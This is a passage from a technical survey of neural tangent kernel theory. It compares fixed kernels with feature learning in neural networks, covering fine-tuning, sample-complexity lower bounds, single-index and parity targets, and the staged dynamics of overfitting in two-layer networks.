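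They point out that the feedforward layers of language models are more than ten times wider, for example 14,336 units in Mistral-7B. This doesn't show that large language models no longer learn features, because the experiments used only 100 training images and the kernel tends to change more when there are more data to fit. In a linearised network with one hidden layer, the weights together move a squared distance of yᵀH⁻¹y, so the width must grow in proportion to this quantity to keep each unit's movement the same. With random labels, the quantity grows at least in proportion to the number of training images, so going from 100 to 50,000 images would raise a threshold of 1,000 units to at least 500,000. Labels that follow a smooth function would raise it much less.

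The threshold also depends on the parameterisation, because under μP each neuron's relative change does not vanish as the width grows. Nikolaou and colleagues caution that widths found in fully connected networks do not carry over directly to transformers.

Their other experiment supports measuring the kernel alongside the loss. Test loss fell at similar rates whether they widened a network trained on a small dataset or gave a small network more data. But the extra width raised the kernel's effective rank and initial trace, while the extra data lowered the effective rank and made the trace grow faster during training.

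### A transformer whose kernel settles

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training inputs for 800 epochs. The difference between the current kernel and a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. From epoch 219 on, plots of the ten-by-ten kernel matrix looked almost identical.

This is evidence that the kernel becomes stable, but not that it stays near its initial value. The large difference at the start means that the kernel moved far before it settled, much as in the ResNet20 experiments. The kernel could also have changed on inputs other than these ten, and slow drift can be hard to see in a plot of the matrix. Reporting the distance to H(0) as well as to the reference kernel would show how much of the training the initial kernel describes.

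### The kernel of a trained network

The kernel of a trained or pretrained network is defined the same way as the initial one, but most of the results about random weights do not apply to it. After training, the kernel depends on the training data as well as the architecture, because the weights do. Two photographs of dogs may have similar gradients in a trained network even if their pixels have little in common. The covariance recursion cannot compute this kernel, and the lower bounds on λ₀ for random networks do not apply to it.

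*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the empirical kernel depends on the chosen inputs, the current parameters and the parameterisation. Two networks that compute the same function can have different kernels. For example, a single active unit with input 1 has output f = a·w and kernel a² + w². The weights (a, w) = (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the kernel is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second.

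The trained kernel is nevertheless useful, for instance in studies of transfer learning, one of the applications that *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists. It can also replace the initial kernel in bounds on test error. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between training and test loss using an effective dimension at the trained weights. If one ignores the curvature of the network's output, this dimension is

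Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ))²,

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the trained kernel matrix divided by n, and λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights. With λ = 0.001, a kernel with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001 has an effective dimension of 250. If training concentrates the same total in ten eigenvalues of 0.1, it falls to 9.8.

The expected gap is of order √(d/n) for effective dimension d, if the penalty is tuned to n and the training loss stays bounded. The theorem assumes that training ends at a local minimum that changes smoothly with the labels. It measures test error on new noisy labels for the same inputs, so it does not cover new inputs.

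### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new task. If the model's outputs are already close to the new targets, small weight changes are enough to fit them, and the model stays close to its linearisation at the pretrained weights. The laziness criterion from the previous section quantifies this and, for an output factor of 1, is |f − y|·|∇²f|/|∇f|². It is small when the initial error is small or the gradients are large.

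The single unit with output a·w shows both cases. Suppose pretraining has left both weights at 1, so the output is 1. If the new target is 1.1, the criterion is 0.05. The linearised unit reaches the target with both weights at 1.05, where the original unit's output is 1.1025, and full training increases the kernel by only 10%. If the new target is 3, the criterion is 1. The linearised solution puts both weights at 2, where the original unit's output is 4, and full training triples the kernel. The unit in the opening section started with both weights at 0.1 and a target of 1, so its criterion was about 50, and its kernel grew a hundredfold.

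When the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning, the model keeps the features it learned in pretraining and combines them in new ways. This is one reason a kernel can describe fine-tuning even when it does not describe pretraining.

The earlier theorems don't directly apply to fine-tuning, because pretrained weights are not independent random draws. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) shows that the kernel stays stable during training from pretrained weights when the network's width and hidden dimension are large enough. The result covers networks that include transformer decoders, the kind of transformer behind most language models. It supports the near-linear view of fine-tuning in principle, but whether a specific model and task are close to this limit must still be measured.

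The six-step test also works for a pretrained model, with the kernel at the pretrained weights as H(0). The model's width is usually fixed, but one can vary the number of examples, the step size and the length of training. The approximation should get worse as each of these increases.

A less obvious failure occurs when the weights of a new output layer start at zero. The output is then zero whatever the pretrained weights are, so its gradient with respect to them is also zero. The initial kernel contains only the output layer's contribution, and the linearised model trains only that layer. In full fine-tuning, the output weights become nonzero after the first step and the lower layers begin to move, which adds terms to the kernel that were absent at the start. Training the new output layer by itself before computing H(0) allows the linearised model to train the lower layers too. Low-rank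 adaptation (LoRA) has a similar problem. It adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and starts one of the two at zero, so the initial kernel contains no contribution from the other.

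## Learning problems where a fixed kernel needs far more data

Experiments on images suggest that networks gain more from extra data than their kernels do, but showing how large this gap can become requires theorems. These exist for some artificial problems in which the target depends on only a few directions or coordinates of a high-dimensional input. A network can find those directions during training, but a fixed kernel has to fit the target as if any direction might matter.

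To keep the formulas simple, input entries here have typical size 1, so inputs have length about √d instead of 1. Errors are mean squared errors on new inputs unless stated otherwise.

### Counting the functions of each degree

The limiting NTK of a fully connected network of any depth depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Rotating all the training inputs and the new input together therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. For such a rotation-invariant kernel, a function of the first coordinate is as hard to learn as the same function of any other direction.

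A lower bound follows from counting. Kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). The targets determine the weights but not the functions, which span a space of at most n dimensions. Now split the target by polynomial degree into parts f₀, f₁, f₂, …, using spherical harmonics. The harmonics of degree k ≥ 1 form a space of dimension

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

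where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a. For large d this is about dᵏ/k!. If the training inputs are uniform on a sphere, the n functions have no preferred orientation among the harmonics of degree k. On average they can therefore capture at most a fraction n/B(d, k) of any one of them. Writing |fₖ|² for the mean square of the degree-k part, the average error is at least

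Σₖ |fₖ|² (1 − n/B(d, k)),

where the sum includes only the degrees for which B(d, k) exceeds n.

In 100 dimensions there are 171,600 harmonics of degree three and 4,416,225 of degree four. With 100,000 examples, a rotation-invariant kernel misses at least 42% of the target's degree-3 part and 98% of its degree-4 part. Changing the loss or the ridge penalty doesn't lower these bounds, because they hold for every weighted sum of the 100,000 kernel functions, even one chosen with knowledge of the target.

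*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a sharper version that holds for nearly every training set, not just on average. If n is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by at least a small power of d, the kernel can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. Kernel ridge regression fits this part once n is well above d^ℓ log d, even with almost no ridge. The error therefore falls in steps as the data grow, first near d examples, then near d², and so on. The result for kernel ridge regression requires the kernel to have large enough eigenvalues at every degree up to ℓ. A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer does not meet this requirement because its kernel cannot fit odd degrees above one.

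The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, but in the kernel regime a fully connected network of any depth does no better than predicting zero until the number of training samples is close to d³, where d is the input dimension.

The same count limits linearised networks of finite width, even with unlimited data. With d = 100 and 1,000 hidden units, the hidden weights provide 100,000 gradient features, which also miss about 98% of a degree-4 harmonic on average. A network that isn't linearised can approximate a smooth function of one direction with a few units, provided their weight vectors point along that direction.

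The kernel's n functions depend only on the inputs, whereas the network's hidden units can turn towards directions that matter for the targets. Symmetry alone doesn't explain the difference in how much data they need, because a fully connected network with normally distributed initial weights also treats all directions alike before training.

### How a gradient step finds a hidden direction

In a single-index model, the target has the form y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector. A multi-index model has several unknown directions. Simon and colleagues list multi-index models among the settings where one can solve for the course of learning.

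Song Mei, Yu Bai and Andrea Montanari proved that if g is the network's activation function, gradient descent on a single unit can learn the target from about d log d examples, under some technical conditions. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with rotation-invariant kernels. Unless g is a polynomial, the error of such a kernel stays above a positive constant when the number of examples n grows like any fixed power of d. The comparison favours the network because the network starts with exactly the right form.

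Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) remove this advantage in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*. They train an ordinary one-hidden-layer ReLU network in stages.

1. Fit a constant and a linear function to the targets and subtract them.

2. Start with hidden weight vectors of length about 1 and output weights of ±1, paired so that the network's output is zero. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels their initial values.

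3. Draw new random biases, then train only the output weights, again with weight decay.

The second stage finds the hidden direction. For a unit with weights w and output weight a, the gradient of the expected loss is −2a E[y x 1(w·x > 0)]. If the inputs are standard normal, the leading term of this expectation is Hw/√(2π), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. For y = g(u·x), that term equals

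c (u·w) u / √(2π),  c = E[g″(u·x)].

The step therefore moves the unit along u or −u, whatever random direction w had. After this step, all hidden units depend on the input almost entirely through u·x, so the last stage only has to fit a function of one variable.

The number of examples needed depends on how large this signal is relative to the sampling error. For a random w, u·w is about 1/√d, so the signal has length of order 1/√d. The measured gradient is an average of n vectors of length about √d, so its random error has length about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the error when n is above order d².

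The theorem assumes standard normal inputs and a target that is a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions. The matrix H must have rank r, so that the average second derivatives reveal every hidden direction, and d must be at least of order r^(3/2). The method then needs about

d²r + d rᵖ

examples and rᵖ hidden units, leaving out logarithms and a factor that grows when H is close to losing rank. Finding the directions takes d²r examples, and fitting the polynomial takes the rest. With d = 100, three hidden directions and degree 4, the two terms are 30,000 and 8,100. Using fresh data for the last stage removes the factor d from the second term.

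### A degree-4 target in 100 dimensions

With z = u·x, consider the target

g(z) = (z² − 1)/2 + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3).

The two terms have degrees two and four, and each has mean square ½. The average second derivative c is 1, so the condition on H holds.

A kernel needs on the order of d⁴ = 10⁸ examples to learn the whole target, while the network needs on the order of d² = 10⁴. Between those sizes, the kernel can learn the quadratic term but little of the other term. Normal inputs in 100 dimensions have nearly equal lengths, so the counting bound applies approximately. By this bound, the kernel's error is at least 0.50 with 10,000 examples and 0.39 with a million. The bound reaches zero at 4.4 million examples, well below 10⁸, because d⁴ leaves out the factor 1/4!. The network's d² also leaves out constants and logarithms, so the ratio of 10,000 describes how the two requirements scale and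 doesn't predict the exact saving.

Damian and colleagues tested this target in 2022 with d = 10, noisy labels and networks of 100 and 1,000 units. Their method reduced the error in excess of the label noise to nearly zero. The linearised network and a network with fixed random hidden weights learned only the quadratic term, and their error stayed at ½.

The method is simpler than ordinary training, in which both layers change together over many steps. The theorem shows that gradients contain enough information to outperform the kernel, but it doesn't cover ordinary training.

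### When examples grow in proportion to the dimension

If the target also has a linear part, the direction can be estimated from the first gradient with fewer examples. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies this case when the number of examples, the dimension and the width all grow in proportion. It shows that the first step moves all hidden units along nearly the same vector, (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, by amounts proportional to their output weights. This vector estimates the linear part of the target, so for a single-index target it points roughly along u, with a signal of order 1 instead of 1/√d.

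With a small step size, the alignment appears only above a threshold. Suppose the width equals d, there are 4d noiseless examples, half of the target's mean square is linear, and the activation function's linear coefficient is 1. Their formula then gives a threshold step size of about 1.15. Below it, the random initial weights mask the new direction, so the leading direction of the weight matrix has no overlap with u in the limit. At step size 2, the squared cosine of the angle between that leading direction and u is 0.44.

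Alignment alone does not beat the kernel. Ba and colleagues refit the output weights on fresh data after the step and find that, with small steps, the result improves on the initial features but not on the best linear predictor. Rotation-invariant kernels cannot beat that predictor either when n is proportional to d. A step √m times as large, which corresponds to μP, can beat it. If both the target and the activation function are the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve), the prediction error after one such step falls in proportion to d/n. For other pairs, one step may not be enough, because the guarantee is useful only if the activation function suits the target.

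Montanari and Wang study two-layer networks trained over many steps. Gradient descent finds the hidden directions only when n/d exceeds a critical value, which depends on the network and the training method. Directions that the early gradients miss can still emerge later from the curvature of the loss.

### Parity and staircase functions

Suppose each input entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄. This is a sparse parity function, which depends only on whether an even or odd number of the four entries are negative. With d = 100, there are 3,921,225 parities of four entries, and any two are uncorrelated. A kernel that depends only on x·x′ gives them all the same eigenvalue. By the same counting argument, the kernel misses at least a fraction 1 − n/3,921,225 of the target on average.

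Only four coordinates matter, but the first gradient contains little information about which ones. The gradient for a hidden unit's weight on x₁ depends on the average of x₂x₃x₄ over the inputs that activate the unit. For random initial weights this average is of order d^(−3/2), or 0.001. Estimating one gradient entry from n examples gives a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting the signal in even one entry takes about a million examples.

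Adding lower-degree terms makes the problem much easier for a network. Consider the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The linear term produces a gradient of order 1 for x₁. Once a unit has a large positive weight on x₁, it is active mainly when x₁ = 1. On those inputs x₁x₂ equals x₂, so x₂ now has a linear effect and the unit can learn it too. The unit learns the next two coordinates in the same way, and each stage needs on the order of d examples.

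The lower-degree terms don't help a kernel in this way. The staircase function has mean square 4. With 10,000 examples, the counting bound implies that the kernel's error is at least 1.93, and nearly all of that comes from the last two terms.

Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz identified the general condition in 2022 and called it the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. Damian and colleagues describe the property as necessary and sufficient for learning from a number of examples linear in d, in the mean-field regime with hidden weights that start at zero. The zero start matters because the function x₁x₂ (XOR) introduces two coordinates at once and fails the condition, yet two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of it from a number of examples linear in d.

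### Targets that give little early signal

The network's advantage in these examples depends on a low-degree part that reveals the relevant directions. For a single-index target with standard normal inputs, suppose the lowest-degree part above the constant has degree k. With a suitable activation function, the first gradient contains a signal of order d^(−(k−1)/2). The signal matches the random error √(d/n) when n is about dᵏ. In 100 dimensions this gives:

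| Lowest degree k | Signal in the first gradient | Examples needed for one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 100,000,000 |

If we remove the quadratic term from the earlier example, a single step needs on the order of 10⁸ examples, as many as the kernel needs.

More steps can help, but Damian and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a broad class of methods that learn about the target only through its average product with chosen functions of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss belongs to this class if each gradient is treated as an average with a small error. High-dimensional spaces contain many nearly perpendicular directions. For two of them, u and v, the corresponding degree-p targets have correlation (u·v)ᵖ, which is about 10⁻⁴ for p = 4 and d = 100. Each average therefore rules out very few candidates. Converted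 into a number of examples, the bound suggests that these methods need at least d^(p/2), which is 10⁴ here.

The conversion is heuristic, because the proof allows the errors to be adversarial while sampling errors are random. In 2024 Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu showed that a two-layer network can get around the bound if training uses the same batch more than once, because the second pass depends on the targets in a more complicated way than the bound allows. The network can then learn any single-index polynomial of fixed degree from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. So a weak first gradient slows learning, but it doesn't always make the problem hard for a network.

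The input distribution can also provide the missing signal. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach showed that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently when the relevant coordinates are distributed differently from the others.

Earlier training on another task can also align the hidden units. If that task depends on the same r directions and satisfies the condition on H, order d²r examples of it are enough. Damian and colleagues prove that retraining the output weights then takes about rᵖ examples of the new task, regardless of d. In their experiments this worked for a pure degree-3 target, for which a kernel or a linearised network would need about d³ examples. A fixed kernel gains nothing from the first task because its features stay the same.

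### When a kernel keeps up

A kernel and a network both need about d examples to learn a linear target in d dimensions. More generally, a kernel does well when the target lies along the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. This is often more likely with real inputs, because most of their variation lies in a few directions.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, quantify this effect. In their model the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² along each of these d₀ directions and variance 1 along the others. The dimension d in the earlier results is then replaced by an effective dimension,

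d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

so fitting a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples. Take d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. If all directions have the same variance, a degree-4 target needs about 10¹² examples. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the rest, d_eff is 16 and about 65,000 examples are enough. The kernel then does as well as if someone had removed the irrelevant directions.

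The theorem assumes a smooth kernel, which excludes the ReLU NTK, but simulations with ReLU followed the predicted pattern. The network had lower error than the kernel, and its error rose less as the variances became more equal.

The same 2020 paper tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A network with one hidden layer and its kernel had similar accuracy on the original images, which vary mostly in their coarse patterns. Adding noise to the fine details of all the training and test images spread the variation over more directions, and the kernel's accuracy fell much faster than the network's. Replacing the coarse patterns with noise, so that the labels depended on fine details, had a similar effect, both here and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A small gap between network and kernel on one image dataset may therefore arise because its labels depend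 on the patterns that vary most across its images.

### Kernels that suit the problem

The lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels don't apply to a kernel that compares inputs only through u·x. Building such a kernel requires knowing u, but the kernel can then learn a smooth function of u·x from a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

The counting argument still limits how low any fixed kernel, symmetric or not, can bring the average error over all parities of four coordinates. With a symmetric kernel, each parity is as hard as the average, but a kernel without this symmetry may do well on a particular target.

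Convolutional kernels use partial knowledge of this kind. Suppose the target is a sum of degree-4 polynomials, each depending on a 3 by 3 patch of a 32 by 32 image. Nine pixels have 715 monomials of degree at most 4, so about 730,000 are enough to cover all 1,024 patch positions. If the same polynomial applies at every position, 715 are enough. A fully connected kernel has to cover all monomials of degree at most 4 in the whole image, about 4.6 × 10¹⁰. Favero showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks adapt to the size of the relevant patches, so a fixed kernel can benefit from this structure.

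A trained network can also supply a suitable kernel. Suppose that all its hidden weight vectors have turned towards u or −u, as after the gradient step above. Its empirical kernel then has the form

p(u·x, u·x′) + (x·x′) q(u·x, u·x′),

where the functions p and q depend on the sizes of the weights. The other directions enter only through the factor x·x′, so the kernel no longer has to allow for millions of degree-4 functions of them.

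Kharel and colleagues, whose bound on the gap between training and test loss uses the trained kernel, also show how the effective dimension in that bound depends on the geometry of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) at the trained weights. If N balls of radius ε cover all these gradients, the effective dimension is at most

N + ε²/λ,

apart from a factor for the curvature of the loss, where λ is the strength of the weight penalty. For example, if the gradients form ten tight groups of radius 0.05 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 12.5 however many parameters the network has. For inputs on a low-dimensional surface, they derive a bound that depends on the dimension of the surface and on how sharply the gradients change along it. These results explain how learned features can reduce the gap, but they take the trained network as given. They don't show how many examples it takes to find such features, as the theorem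 of Damian and colleagues does.

### Features first, overfitting later

A network that finds the right direction can lose the benefit if it trains for too long. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses gradient flow on noisy single-index data over a much longer period than one step. The network divides its output by its width m, as in the mean-field limit, and starts with small output weights. The number of examples n grows in proportion to md. The main illustration uses n/(md) = 0.3, which would be 30,000 examples if d = 100 and m = 1,000.

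Training goes through three stages. In the first, whose length doesn't depend on the width, the hidden units learn the direction u, and the training and test errors fall together. In the second, which is long, the training error falls slowly, the test error stays roughly constant and the output weights grow. The third begins at times of order m, when the network starts to fit the noise. Its training error eventually goes to zero, while its test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel doesn't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this last stage feature unlearning, because the network loses the low-dimensional structure it had learned.

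In this setting, larger networks overfit later. Doubling both the width and the number of examples roughly doubles the time available to stop training before the last stage. The delay occurs because the output weights must grow to an average size of order √m to fit the noise, compared with order 1 in the first stage. Damian and colleagues use weight decay on the output weights, which limits this growth.

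The order of the stages also depends on the starting scale. If the output weights start large, the network can fit the noise without first learning features. Two networks of the same width can therefore reach zero training error in different ways, and the training error doesn't show whether either of them used the hidden direction.

The analysis uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors on the training examples by Gaussian random functions with the same means and covariances. Simulations of actual networks agree well with it, and two rigorous results support the late onset of overfitting. The full analysis covers only one hidden direction, which must appear in the linear part of the target. It therefore leaves out targets with a weak first gradient, where finding the features would itself take much longer.
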